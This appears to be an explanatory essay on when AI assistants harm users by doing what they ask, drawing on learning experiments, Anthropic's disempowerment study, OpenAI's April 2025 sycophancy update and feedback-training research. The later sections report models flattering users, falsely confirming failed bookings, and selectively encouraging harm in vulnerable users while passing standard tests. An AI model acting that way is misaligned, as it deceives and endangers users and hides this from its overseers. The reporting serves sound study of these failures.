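With a β of 0.5, the trainee's later loss of 50 minutes counts as 25, which is less than the 30 minutes she saves now, so she delegates. If she had decided a week earlier, both the saving and the loss would have been in the future. They would have counted as 15 and 25 minutes, and she would have chosen to write the report herself. She can therefore sincerely plan every Sunday to do her own writing and still prefer to delegate it every Monday.

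O'Donoghue and Rabin distinguish people who foresee their own present bias from "naive" people who don't. Writing the report takes effort now and brings its reward later. On such tasks, even a slight present bias can severely harm naive people, who keep putting the task off because they believe they will do it next time.

Showing the trainee how much she loses in total by delegating may be enough to change her mind if she has never worked it out. But if she is present-biased, she may agree with the total and still delegate the report.

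### When regret is evidence of harm

Years later the trainee may say that she should have written her own reports. Informed regret is a user's later judgment, made knowing the facts, that the series of requests was a mistake. It concerns the whole series rather than a particular message. Such regret is useful evidence of cumulative harm, but people can also regret a series that was a reasonable choice.

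Present bias raises the question of which of a person's conflicting judgments should count. O'Donoghue and Rabin admit that it is difficult in principle to say what is better for someone who disagrees with herself at different times. They favour a "long-run perspective", meaning what she would want, if fully informed, for the whole pattern of her future behaviour. White's hypothetical plan leads to much the same test. An investigator can ask whether the user would have chosen this pattern of use if she had known at the outset what she could reasonably have known. If she would have rejected it, her later regret is evidence that the series of requests harmed her.

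Hindsight can also produce regret. Suppose the trainee had good reason to expect to write only 50 reports unaided in her career, and then her industry unexpectedly banned assistants. An investigator should count the 66 hours she lost, but her pattern of requests was sensible at the time.

Changed tastes can also lead to regret. A man who delegated his letters for twenty years may take up fiction at fifty and wish he had practised. If he cared nothing for writing before, his regret comes from his new interest. An investigator should look for earlier messages or conversations in which he mentioned wanting to keep the skill, because they are better evidence than his memory of what he wanted.

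Regret is also biased. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes evidence that people give less weight to past satisfactions than to future ones. When the trainee looks back, the 100 hours she saved are behind her and the slow reports are still to come. Even if she has only 50 of them to write, which leaves her 83 hours better off, she may feel that delegating was a mistake. Someone asking about her regret should also ask what she did with the saved time.

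People can be harmed without regretting what happened. The student who stopped seeing his friends because of a jealous companion character may say a year later that he doesn't miss them. If the character's behaviour changed what he cares about, his contentment is weak evidence that the change was good for him.

### Whether silence can be faithful

A critic may object that an assistant that foresees such a loss and says nothing isn't serving the user's real intent. On this view, the trainee's assistant served her poorly, so her loss isn't an example of harm from faithful service.

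The answer depends on what an assistant is supposed to follow. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), the philosopher Iason Gabriel distinguished a person's instructions, intentions, preferences and interests, among other possibilities. He also separated the preferences people reveal by their behaviour from those they would have if rational and informed. These standards can lead to different results for the trainee's next report.

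| What the assistant follows | What happens to the next report |
|---|---|
| Her instructions | The assistant writes what her words literally ask for |
| Her intentions | It writes the report she meant, even if she worded the request badly |
| Her revealed preferences | It writes the report, because she has always chosen to delegate |
| Her informed preferences | It coaches her instead, if that is what she would want once she had weighed the full cost |
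| Her interests | It does what is best for her, even if she would still disagree |

An assistant that faithfully does what the user asks is, by definition, following her intentions. The critic wants it to follow her informed preferences or her interests, which is a different standard and may well be a better one.

The critic is sometimes right even by the narrower standard. The trainee may also have sincerely asked the assistant in January to warn her if she was slipping, because she wanted to stay good at writing reports. If the assistant has access to that request in June and doesn't warn her that she is slipping, it has failed to do what she asked.

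Usually the assistant sees only a request for a report, which doesn't show how many reports the trainee will later write alone. Suppose she will write either 500 or 50. The expected time lost by delegating exceeds the 30 minutes she saves only if the chance of 500 is above about 56%, and she may not know that chance herself. This uncertainty is a good reason for the assistant not to refuse, but it should still mention the trade-off once. A sentence about it takes her a few seconds to read, and even a small chance of a large loss justifies that.

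Even after a warning, the trainee may ask for the report, like the woman who was too busy for a writing lesson. If she knew the facts when she decided, it is hard to call the assistant unfaithful for writing it. Refusing would be paternalistic, because it would put the assistant's estimate of what is good for her above her own decision about her work. The critic can reply that a refusal serves what she would want on reflection. But the assistant would then have to decide which of her conflicting wishes is the real one, and it could easily be wrong. An assistant that gives warnings would probably prevent some of the regret, but it could prevent all of it only by sometimes overriding sincere requests.

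The charge of paternalism is weaker if she asked in advance to be refused. *Golden Eggs and Hyperbolic Discounting* (Laibson, 1997) shows that people whose preferences shift in this way have a motive to constrain their future choices. If the trainee asks the assistant in January to refuse all her reports until summer, a refusal in March carries out her instruction. But her request in March may be just as sincere, and the word "faithful" doesn't settle which of the two the assistant should follow.

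An assistant may also fail to warn users because its developer wants to maximize use. Suppose a developer tests a warning about lost practice, finds that people who see it use the assistant less, and so removes it. The trainee still gets every report she asks for, but she might have stopped asking sooner if she had seen the warning. If so, part of her loss comes from the developer's reliance on the usage measure, however one defines "faithful".

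## Evidence of harm from assistants that did what was asked

To show that an assistant caused harm by doing what it was asked, a study has to find people who asked for something, received it and ended up worse off on a measured outcome. It also has to give reason to think that the harm did not come from building the assistant to maximize use. Experiments on learning provide the cleanest evidence. Records of everyday use are closer to the harms people worry about, but they make it harder to rule out other causes.

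Researchers have compared people who had an assistant with people who had none. No experiment has compared assistants built with and without a usage measure, so none directly tests whether usage-seeking caused the harm. The main experiments also used models from OpenAI, which looks at usage patterns before it releases a version. The argument that usage-seeking was not the cause therefore rests on what happened in the sessions. People worked on tasks set by the researchers, and the replies that kept them from learning were plain answers to their questions, which a model built without any usage measure would also have given.

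### Better practice, worse exams

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) tested two chatbots in high-school mathematics classes in Turkey. According to Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine, one group of students practised with GPT Base, which worked much like ordinary ChatGPT. A second group used GPT Tutor, which drew on input from teachers and gave hints instead of answers. A third had only traditional resources such as the textbook. Nearly a thousand students took part, and the practice covered about 15% of the year's curriculum.

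*Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, an earlier version of the paper, reports that during practice, students with GPT Base did 48% better than those without a chatbot, and students with GPT Tutor did 127% better. When the researchers then took the chatbots away, the GPT Base students did 17% worse than those who had never had one. The safeguards in GPT Tutor prevented most of this loss.

Both chatbots ran on GPT-4, so any usage measure that had shaped the model affected both. The loss depended mainly on what the researchers built around the model, and in particular on whether students could get the chatbot to give them answers. Many students wanted it to, and one of the researchers, Alp Sungu, said in PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning* that students tend to use standard tools "as an answer machine". Students with GPT Base also thought they had learned more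 than their exams showed.

The experiment has one flaw as evidence of harm from assistants that do what they are asked: some of GPT Base's answers were wrong, and students copied them without understanding the material. A student who asks for the solution to an equation wants the correct one, so a wrong answer is a mistake, like the wrong medicine dose. Part of the drop in exam scores may therefore come from these mistakes, and not from maximizing use or doing only what was asked. GPT Tutor could also have done better partly because it was more accurate, if the teachers' input prevented errors.

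Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* by giving the assistant the correct solutions in advance. They ran three experiments with 1,222 people in the United States. In the first, participants worked through twelve fraction problems, and some had GPT-5 in a sidebar, where they could type "answer?" to get the solution. The researchers then removed the sidebar without warning, and everyone did three more problems alone. Participants could skip any problem, and because there was no penalty for a wrong answer, the researchers treated skipping as a sign of giving up.

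| Experiment | Problems solved alone, after using AI | Problems solved alone, without earlier AI | Skipped, after using AI | Skipped, without earlier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, with a pretest | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first row exaggerates the loss. Liu and colleagues excluded everyone who solved fewer than three of the twelve practice problems, but people who were bad at fractions could solve three with the assistant's help. The comparison group therefore lost its weakest members, 43 of 163, while the AI group lost only 6 of 191. In the second experiment, the researchers instead excluded people based on three easy problems given before any help was available. The two groups then lost similar shares, and the gap in problems solved shrank from 17 percentage points to 6. The difference in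 skipping was small enough to be chance. Six points is the better estimate for fractions, though the reading experiment, which also had a pretest, found a gap of 13.

These sessions left little room for usage-seeking because they lasted about fifteen minutes, everyone had a fixed list of problems, and the pay was the same however long anyone talked to the assistant. Annoyance at losing the assistant may explain some of the effect, since annoyed people may rush or skip problems. In the second experiment the comparison group also lost a sidebar, but theirs held only three worked solutions they had already seen, so losing it was less annoying. The researchers tested people immediately and do not know whether the effect lasts for hours or days.

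### What people asked the assistant to do

The loss was concentrated among people who asked for answers. In the second experiment, 61% of the AI group said they had used the assistant mainly to get answers, and they later solved 65% of the problems without it. The 27% who said they had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, about the same as the comparison group's 77%. The remaining 12%, who said they had not used the assistant, solved 89%.

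People who ignored the assistant did 12 points better than the comparison group, even though the two groups had much the same experience, so the other figures need to be read with caution. Those who ignored it were probably better at fractions, or more willing to work, before the experiment began. People who asked for answers may have been worse at fractions or less willing to work, which would explain part of their low score. The groups had done about equally well on the pretest, but three easy problems are a crude measure of ability and a poor test of patience.

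In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) found a similar split among programmers. They recruited 52 people who wrote Python code at least once a week but had never used Trio, a library of ready-made code for programs that do several things at once. Each participant had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio. Everyone had instructions and web search, and half also had a GPT-4o assistant that could write the complete correct code if asked. All participants then took a quiz, without AI, on the concepts they had just used.

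The assistant group scored 4.15 points lower out of 27, a gap of about 15 percentage points. Anthropic, where Tamkin works, reports a slightly wider gap in its summary, with averages of 50% for the assistant group and 67% for the other. The assistant group also finished about two minutes sooner, but a difference that small could be due to chance. They fell furthest behind on questions about finding faults in code, and the screen recordings suggest this was because they had less practice fixing errors. The median programmer ran into one error with the assistant and three without it.

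The recordings also let Shen and Tamkin sort the assistant's users by what they asked for.

| How they used the assistant | People | Average time (minutes) | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Began with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Had it find and fix errors again and again | 4 | 31 | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 | 65% |
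| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Asked for code, then for help understanding it | 2 | 24 | 86% |

The groups are tiny and people chose their own approach, so the scores cannot show what any one approach does to a typical programmer. But they all had the same assistant, which wrote code or explained Trio depending on what they asked for. This suggests that the difference in scores came from the requests.

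The researchers had told everyone to finish as fast as possible. The people who kept asking the assistant to fix errors took longest and learned least. A developer who judged versions of the assistant by the number of messages users sent would have counted those sessions as successes. Heavy use can therefore accompany a bad outcome even when nobody involved wants a long session.

Some programmers also wanted this help enough to break the rules. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot study, 35% of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, and about a quarter did in the next pilot despite stricter warnings. The researchers had to change recruitment platforms and check screen recordings. In the main study, some who had used the assistant expressed mild regret within the hour, writing that they felt "lazy" and wished they had paid more attention to how Trio worked.

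### Whether the lost learning is a harm

An assistant can also teach. In a trial with 274 people, *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* (2024) found learning gains of 17% among people who received mathematics help written by ChatGPT, against 1.85% among people who received none. Help written by human tutors produced smaller gains than ChatGPT's, but the difference was not reliable. Together with the results for GPT Tutor and for people who asked for hints, this trial is strong evidence against the claim that AI help in general damages learning, and the damage appears when the assistant does work that the person needed to practise.

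The experiments cannot show how such losses develop over years. Shen and Tamkin's sessions took about an hour. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education* (2026), which pools the results of many studies, found no clear difference between shorter and longer periods of use. If losses built up steadily, longer studies might show worse results, but a pooled analysis can easily miss such a pattern, and studies of university courses don't follow students through their careers.

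Liu and colleagues suggest two reasons why the loss could grow, though they tested neither. People who get used to answers in seconds may come to find unaided work slow and hard, which makes them more likely to delegate the next task. And people who never work alone do not find out what they are capable of. Both resemble the trainee's position, in which each delegated report makes it more tempting to delegate the next, and both could happen even if the developer did not want more usage. Liu and colleagues blame assistants built to be as helpful as possible in the moment.

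A lower test score is not always a harm. Sharma and colleagues count the loss of a skill as disempowering only when a person needs that skill to see the world accurately, to judge by their own values or to act on them. Being a little worse at fractions probably doesn't harm an adult with a phone, and the participants in Liu and colleagues' experiments had no reason to care about their scores. Liu and colleagues reply that fractions matter because algebra depends on them, which is a good argument about children. The case for harm is stronger for programmers, because someone who cannot find faults in code cannot check what an assistant writes. It is strongest for the Turkish students, who were in class to learn mathematics and whose exam results fell.

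### Messages that people asked for and regretted

Outside the classroom, the main evidence is Sharma and colleagues' study of conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. To protect privacy, AI models read and rated the conversations, and the researchers worked from summaries of groups of similar ones. They looked for three kinds of "disempowerment potential", meaning features of a conversation that could lead someone to false beliefs, value judgments that are not really their own, or actions that go against their values. Anthropic's summary gives how often the potential was severe.

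| Kind of distortion | What typically happens | Typical request | Severe potential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality | Claude confirms a doubtful belief | "Am I crazy?" | 1 in 1,300 conversations |
| Value judgment | Claude rules on who is right or what kind of person someone is | "Am I wrong?" | 1 in 2,100 |
| Action | Claude writes the message or makes the decision | "What should I say?" | 1 in 6,000 |

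Milder forms of each were far more common, at 1 in 50 to 1 in 70. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with under 1% of those on software development.

Only part of this is evidence of harm from doing what users asked, and action distortion fits best. In one group of conversations, users had Claude write romantic messages over 50 to 100 or more exchanges, with emojis and instructions on how many hours to wait before sending. They asked for "the script", used it with little or no change and came straight back for the next line. In about fifty other cases, users sent messages that Claude had drafted or coached to partners, former partners or relatives, and then told Claude that they regretted it. Some wrote "It wasn't me" or that they should have listened to their intuition. Some had been blocked or rejected, and others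 had made a family conflict worse. Across the sample, about 1 conversation in 5,600 contained signs that someone had acted against their values in this way.

Unlike the woman who can no longer write her own messages, these users may write perfectly well, and one message was enough to cause the harm. Sharma and colleagues stress that people can be disempowered without losing any ability.

"It wasn't me" is also ambiguous. The user may have wanted a message in his own voice and got one that sounded like a stranger, which is poor service. Or he may have wanted a cleverer message than he could have written, got it, and later wished he had been himself, in which case Claude did what he asked. The summaries do not separate the two, so the number of regretted messages is somewhat higher than the number of cases where Claude did what was asked.

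In most cases of reality distortion, the assistant did not do what the user asked. In the severe cases, users described being watched or persecuted and asked whether they were imagining it, and Claude answered with words such as "CONFIRMED". A person who sincerely asks whether a belief is true wants an accurate answer. Claude's agreement was sycophancy, which Sharma and colleagues found was the most common way conversations distorted people's beliefs.

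Value judgments fall between the other two categories. A user who asks "am I wrong?" about a quarrel wants a verdict. But Claude has heard only one side, and when it calls an absent partner "toxic" or "narcissistic", it goes beyond the evidence it has. The best evidence of harm from assistants that did what was asked is therefore in the rarest of the three categories.

### Satisfied users

Claude's users can rate a conversation thumbs-up or thumbs-down. In a sample of more than 500,000 rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for any of the three distortions received a higher share of thumbs-up than average. The share was below average in conversations where users appeared to have acted or judged against their own values.

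The fall in ratings is less informative than it looks, because the researchers often identified these cases by the user's expressions of regret, and someone who has just written "you made me do stupid things" is unlikely to press thumbs-up. The high ratings beforehand are more informative, and suggest that people liked getting the script or the verdict, as the theory of regretted sequences would predict. But each rating covers a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same user would have rated a more cautious reply.

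Some users acted on false beliefs they had adopted by cancelling subscriptions, ending relationships or confronting people they suspected, and their conversations still received above-average ratings. Most expressed continued belief rather than regret. They did not have the facts they needed for informed regret, so an investigator who relies on complaints will hear about some of the regretted messages but miss most of the delusions.

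### Other explanations for Claude's behaviour

In Anthropic's interpretation, the users were not "passively manipulated". They asked for these outputs, Claude provided them, and the users usually accepted them without objection. That bears on the request question. On the usage question, the study does not compare versions of Claude built with and without a usage measure, and it reports no sign that such a measure shaped the replies. Anthropic staff led the work, and outsiders cannot read the conversations. So nobody has produced evidence for a "yes" on the usage question, but this is weaker than the case the learning experiments make for a "no".

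Approval is more likely than usage to influence Claude, because Claude's training draws partly on human feedback. Sharma and colleagues tested whether a preference model, the kind of model used to score replies in that training, would favour disempowering replies. They wrote 360 prompts designed to invite such replies and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer each one 32 times. They then picked the answer the preference model scored highest from increasingly large sets of answers. If the model tended to score disempowering replies higher, their share among the picked answers should have risen as the sets grew, but it barely changed.

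So this scorer pushed Claude neither towards disempowering replies nor away from them. The prompts were artificial, and the model that graded the answers was inconsistent. The method was also limited because the 32 answers came from a finished model that had already been trained with human feedback. If that training had made Claude too ready to oblige, every set of answers would have reflected it.

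In the rated conversations, the share with moderate or severe potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025, particularly after May 2025, around the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4. This timing also raises the suspicion that something in how Anthropic trained the new models caused the rise. But the rise was gradual, and Sharma and colleagues could not rule out other causes, such as a change in who gives ratings or a greater willingness to confide in Claude. A shift towards riskier subjects does not fully explain the rise, because the rates also rose within those subjects.

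The researchers think their study undercounts actual harm because they examined each conversation separately. They could not see a user who regretted a message the following week, or one whose confidence faded over a year. The severe rates, however, may be too high. In a check against human ratings, over 95% of the AI's ratings were within one level of the human's, so it could still have rated some moderate cases as severe. Moderate potential for action distortion occurred in about 1 conversation in 113, roughly fifty times as often as severe potential. If the AI had rated just 2% of those moderate cases as severe, that error alone would produce a severe rate of about 1 in 5,650, nearly all of the reported rate.

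### Reassurance that keeps a disorder going

People with obsessive-compulsive disorder have unwanted, frightening thoughts and feel driven to seek relief by repeating certain acts, such as asking for reassurance. Suppose a man fears that he has caught HIV from a door handle and asks a chatbot, which correctly tells him that this cannot happen. He feels better for twenty minutes, then wonders whether he mentioned the cut on his finger.

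Clinicians understood this cycle before chatbots existed. *The role of reassurance seeking in obsessive compulsive disorder* (2020) explains that reassurance lowers anxiety temporarily but helps keep the symptoms going in the long run, because the person never learns that the feared event would not have happened even without reassurance. The best-supported psychological treatment, exposure and response prevention, has patients face what they fear without performing the ritual so that they can learn this.

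Zaboski, Sugino and King (2026), in *The Patient–AI Relationship in Obsessive–Compulsive and Related Disorders*, argue that a chatbot can undermine that treatment. Relatives get tired of the question, friends push back, and therapists set limits, but a chatbot answers every time, within seconds, and the man can rephrase his question until the reply fits his exact fear. Sycophancy may add to the problem if the chatbot goes along with the fear and starts listing remote dangers. The cycle can continue without it, though, even when every reply is accurate and he sincerely wants the answer each time he asks.

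The comparison with families is the best reason to think that this harm can occur without usage-seeking. When relatives keep answering the same anxious questions, symptoms often worsen and treatment tends to work less well, even though the relatives aren't trying to make the person come back more often. Zaboski and colleagues say that a person who answered instantly, with certainty and without limit would do the same damage as a chatbot.

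This remains an argument by analogy, because no study has yet tested whether reassurance from a chatbot interferes with treatment. Zaboski and colleagues propose several tests. One would vary the certainty and speed of the answers while keeping the source the same, to find out whether certainty and speed cause the harm. Another would measure whether the purpose of a patient's AI use predicts the outcome of treatment better than its frequency does. They accept that their case would be weaker if frequency were the better predictor.

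*Problematic Reliance on Generative AI in an Anxious Young Adult* (Armstrong, 2026) describes a case closer to the message-writing example. A woman in her mid-twenties with an anxiety disorder and depression, who had done well in her studies, at work and socially, came to rely on ChatGPT to write emails, interpret what people meant, predict the future and make decisions. She grew increasingly uncomfortable doing these things alone. ChatGPT gave her the help she asked for, but her anxiety may have driven both the requests and the discomfort. She was also using a commercial product whose maker tracks return visits, so her case, unlike the fifteen-minute experiment with fractions, leaves open whether design to increase use contributed to the harm.

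## When the training signal is the user's approval

Flattery is the hardest behaviour to classify using the two questions. Training on user approval can teach a model to flatter even if the developer ignores usage, and because people enjoy flattery, they may use the model more, as if the developer had rewarded use. But users who wanted an honest opinion did not ask for flattery. The best-documented case is an update to ChatGPT that OpenAI released in April 2025 and withdrew within days.

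### The April 2025 update

ChatGPT's default model was then GPT-4o. For the April version, engineers worked on its memory, gave it fresher data and added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI says this signal is often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but it can favour agreeable answers. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but in the company's early assessment, together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

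An invented calculation shows how changes that are harmless separately can do this together. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports that one user mockingly asked the updated ChatGPT about opening a "soggy cereal cafe", and ChatGPT replied that the idea "has potential". Suppose the main signal gives an honest answer to that question 8 points and a flattering one 5, while the ratings signal gives them 4 and 9.

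| Weight on main signal | Weight on user ratings | Score of honest answer | Score of flattering answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 8.0 | 5.0 |
| 80% | 20% | 7.2 | 5.8 |
| 60% | 40% | 6.4 | 6.6 |

The honest answer still scores much higher when a fifth of the weight is moved to ratings. Moving another fifth gives the flattering answer the higher score, and reinforcement learning then makes flattery more likely. OpenAI has not published its real reward weights.

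Hill and Valentino-DeVries, who interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for The New York Times, report that the engineers built many candidate versions. They kept the handful that scored highest on intelligence and safety and tried those on some users in A/B tests. Staff called the standout version HH. Four employees said that users preferred its responses and were more likely to come back to it daily.

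Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, then tried HH and said it felt off because it was too eager to keep the conversation going and praised users extravagantly. The team opened a Slack channel to discuss the problem. OpenAI's own rules for the model supported the team's objection, stating that the assistant "exists to help the user, not flatter them", as Fortune reported. But the company did not require a version to pass a sycophancy test before release, and it relied on the A/B results.

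OpenAI began the release on Thursday, April 24, and finished it the next day. Users complained at once. Late on Sunday the company changed the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before each conversation, to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

The ratings signal may not have been the only cause. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* on the episode quotes Aidan McLaughlin, who designed models at OpenAI, as saying that the update launched with a system message that had unintended effects. If so, some of the flattery came from the system message and would have appeared whatever rewards the model was trained on.

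### Approval in training, approval and usage in selection

In training, the new signal measured approval. Neither OpenAI's account nor the newspaper's mentions a reward for time spent or return visits.

The choice between versions was different, because OpenAI's A/B tests recorded usage patterns as well as ratings. OpenAI reported only that the people who tried the update seemed to like it. The employees who spoke to the newspaper said that those people also returned more often. Anyone relying on the company's account alone would think that approval had decided the choice.

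Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that OpenAI hired an audience-measurement firm in early 2023 to track how often people used the product. Some colleagues asked why usage mattered. By April 2025, the share of users who came back daily or weekly had become an important measure. This is the best public evidence that a usage measure helped OpenAI choose between versions of a general-purpose assistant.

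This case doesn't show that measuring return visits changed the outcome, because HH also won on ratings and OpenAI would probably have released it on those alone. The usage figures may still have had some influence, since the Model Behavior team had to argue against two favourable results instead of one. The evidence would be clearer if users had rated one version higher but returned more often to another. Nobody outside the company knows whether that has happened.

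The problem continued after OpenAI withdrew HH. The company restored a version from late March, known internally as GG, which was one of "the last couple of" updates that Sam Altman, the chief executive, had described as too sycophantic. OpenAI kept GG because going back further would have meant losing improvements in mathematics, science and coding. Hundreds of millions of people a day then used GG until August, when OpenAI replaced it with a less flattering default model, GPT-5. HH was in general use for only a few days, so it can explain few of the delusions and deaths linked to ChatGPT.

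Much less is public about how OpenAI trained and chose GG. Hill and Valentino-DeVries say that a series of updates in early 2025 raised usage, but getting better at mathematics can also raise a model's usage. An investigator who finds harm from GG therefore needs further evidence before applying the explanation for HH.

Some users found GPT-5 cold. In October 2025 Turley told all employees that the safer chatbot wasn't connecting with people, declared a "Code Orange" and linked to a memo that set a company goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. OpenAI could have pursued that goal through advertising or lower prices as well as by changing the model.

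### What a model learns from ratings alone

HH mixed approval with usage and several other changes. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied approval on its own in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training, and had another model play the users and rate its replies. In each round, they collected conversations with the latest version of the model, marked the best-rated as thumbs-up and the worst-rated as thumbs-down, and trained the model towards the thumbs-up conversations and away from the thumbs-down ones.

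They used four settings, and in each the simulated users rewarded a particular kind of bad answer.

| Setting | The user's situation | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Wants to do something harmful, such as taking drugs, and likes encouragement | Encourage it, sometimes with practical advice |
| Booking | Wants a ticket, but the booking tool fails out of sight | Say the booking succeeded, or talk the user out of the trip |
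| Advice | Is unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | Leave out the drawbacks, so that more users went ahead |
| Politics | Reveals an opinion while asking a question | Agree strongly, however extreme the opinion |

Each conversation ended after one or two exchanges, so the model could not be rewarded for prolonging it. Harmful flattery still emerged within a few rounds of training. This is strong evidence that training on user approval can produce such flattery without any measure of usage.

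The booking result also shows that users can approve of a response that doesn't serve them. Nobody who asks for a plane ticket wants a false confirmation. The lie earned a thumbs-up only because the user couldn't see that the booking had failed, and a traveller who reaches the airport without a ticket is unlikely to become a regular user.

#### Targeting a small minority

In one version of the therapy setting, only 2% of users rewarded the chatbot for encouraging harmful behavior. Their background descriptions suggested that they were gullible or depended on the chatbot. After training, the model encouraged these users to do harmful things and gave the others sound advice.

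Suppose that out of 1,000 users, 20 give a thumbs-up only to encouragement and 980 only to caution. A model that cautions everyone pleases 98% of them. To please them all, it has to tell the two groups apart, and training rewards it for doing so. The overall approval rate then rises by just two percentage points, which few developers would find suspicious.

Such a model is also hard to detect. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed little change even when every user rewarded bad answers, and no change when only 2% did. In an example given by Micah Carroll, one of the lead authors, a simulated therapist recommended methamphetamine to a fictional former addict named Pedro only when its memory indicated that he depended on its guidance. Carroll told The Washington Post that most users would see only reasonable answers and that only the company could detect the harmful ones,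 in remarks reproduced in Slashdot's *Harmful Responses Observed from LLMs Optimized for Human Feedback*.

Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. Mixing ordinary safety examples into the training data did little, even when they made up three quarters of it. Having another model discard harmful conversations before training worked better in some settings. In the booking setting, this filter stopped the model from falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded, but the model learned to discourage people from travelling instead, which the filter was less likely to catch.

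These experiments are limited because the researchers wrote the instructions that made simulated users reward harm, and they admit that the advice setting was unrealistic. The results show what ratings can teach a model if some people reward bad answers, but not how many people do. Real users do sometimes reward bad answers. In the Claude data, conversations with a potential for disempowerment received more thumbs-up than average.

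### What flattery does to people

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured how common flattery by AI is and how it affects users. Across 11 models, AI endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The researchers also gave the models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had judged all of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models sided with them in 51% of cases.

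They tested a version of GPT-4o from November 2024, so the April update exaggerated an existing tendency. The survey does not establish where that tendency came from. Williams and colleagues note that researchers still don't know how much sycophancy comes from reinforcement learning and how much from pre-training text, in which people often agree with each other.

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a quarrel and read either a reply that took their side or one that told them they were wrong. In the third, they discussed a real quarrel from their past with a chatbot for eight exchanges. Everyone then rated, from 1 to 7, how right they had been and how willing they were to make amends, for instance by apologizing. The table shows how much flattery changed these ratings.

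| Experiment | Participants | Feeling of being right | Willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined quarrel, with a warm or a neutral tone | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined quarrel, with the reply credited to a person or an AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Real quarrel, live chat | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

Neither the tone nor the supposed author of the reply changed these effects much. When participants wrote to the other person in the quarrel, 50% apologized or admitted fault after flattery, compared with 75% without it. They still rated the flattering replies as better and trusted their source more. In the live chat, they also rated their likelihood of using the chatbot again for similar questions 13% higher.

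The comparison may exaggerate the effect of flattery. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) explain in a preprint of the same title that the other chatbot in the live chat was instructed to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Some of the gap may therefore come from people who softened after criticism, and some of the 13% from people who didn't want to hear more of it. The team had considered a neutral chatbot but found that people often took neutral replies as agreement. The "dependence" in the title is also based on what people said they intended to do after a single conversation, rather than on an observed habit.

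#### Three weeks of flattery

*Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) addressed two of these problems by adding a neutral chatbot and following people for longer. The researchers made the neutral chatbot by using a second model call to strip affirming language from GPT-4o's replies. In their main experiment, they assigned 1,364 people to a flattering, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to none. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations over three weeks about personal matters, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. The researchers chose topics on which uncritical support could do damage.

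People who used the flattering chatbot ended up less satisfied with their real-life social interactions than people who used the neutral one, at 5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale. The effect was small, a fifth of a standard deviation, and the flattered group spent just as much time with others. The flattering chatbot also narrowed by 0.37 points the gap between how inclined people were to ask friends and family for advice and how inclined they were to ask the chatbot. Ibrahim and colleagues link the lower satisfaction to how well people felt understood by the chatbot compared with other people. The neutral group felt better understood by other people by 0.56 points, and the flattered group by only 0.13.

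A shorter experiment with 592 people suggests one way this could start. After one flattering conversation, participants expected that a friend, partner or relative would take slightly more effort to understand them, and they felt less need to discuss the matter further.

However, in a separate study of 1,099 people, a single flattering conversation did not make participants blame the other person in a conflict more than a neutral conversation did. This supports the suspicion that the condemning chatbot accounts for part of what Cheng and colleagues found, although the two teams asked different questions.

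Neither team could test whether flattery increases use, because both fixed the number of conversations or exchanges in advance, and Ibrahim and colleagues paid a bonus for completing all 12. Ibrahim's team did let another 500 people try all three chatbots without labels and pick one to continue with, and 54.6% picked the flattering one. These people tended to say that it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the others to say that the chatbot they picked gave the most useful advice. The evidence that flattery brings people back in real life is HH's A/B test, but the employees gave no figures for it, and flattery was only one of several changes in it.

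### A man who asks to hear that he was right

Suppose a man has quarrelled with his brother about who should care for their mother. He tells a chatbot he knows there are two sides, but tonight he just wants to hear that he was right. It says he was. He feels better, presses thumbs-up and doesn't call his brother. Months later they still aren't speaking, and he regrets it.

His request was sincere, and a chatbot with no usage measure behind it could have given the same reply. By the two questions, this harm comes from the request alone. Nobody could tell from the reply how the developer trained the model, because a faithful assistant, a model trained on ratings and a model trained on usage might all have written it. Their replies differ when he asks for something else. The table shows the behaviour that each kind of training would favour on its own.

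| What he writes | Faithful assistant | Model trained on ratings | Model trained on usage |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Just tell me I was right." | Tells him so | Tells him so | Tells him so and asks what else his brother has done |
| "Be honest, was I right?" | Gives an honest assessment | Tells him he was right | Gives whichever answer keeps him writing |
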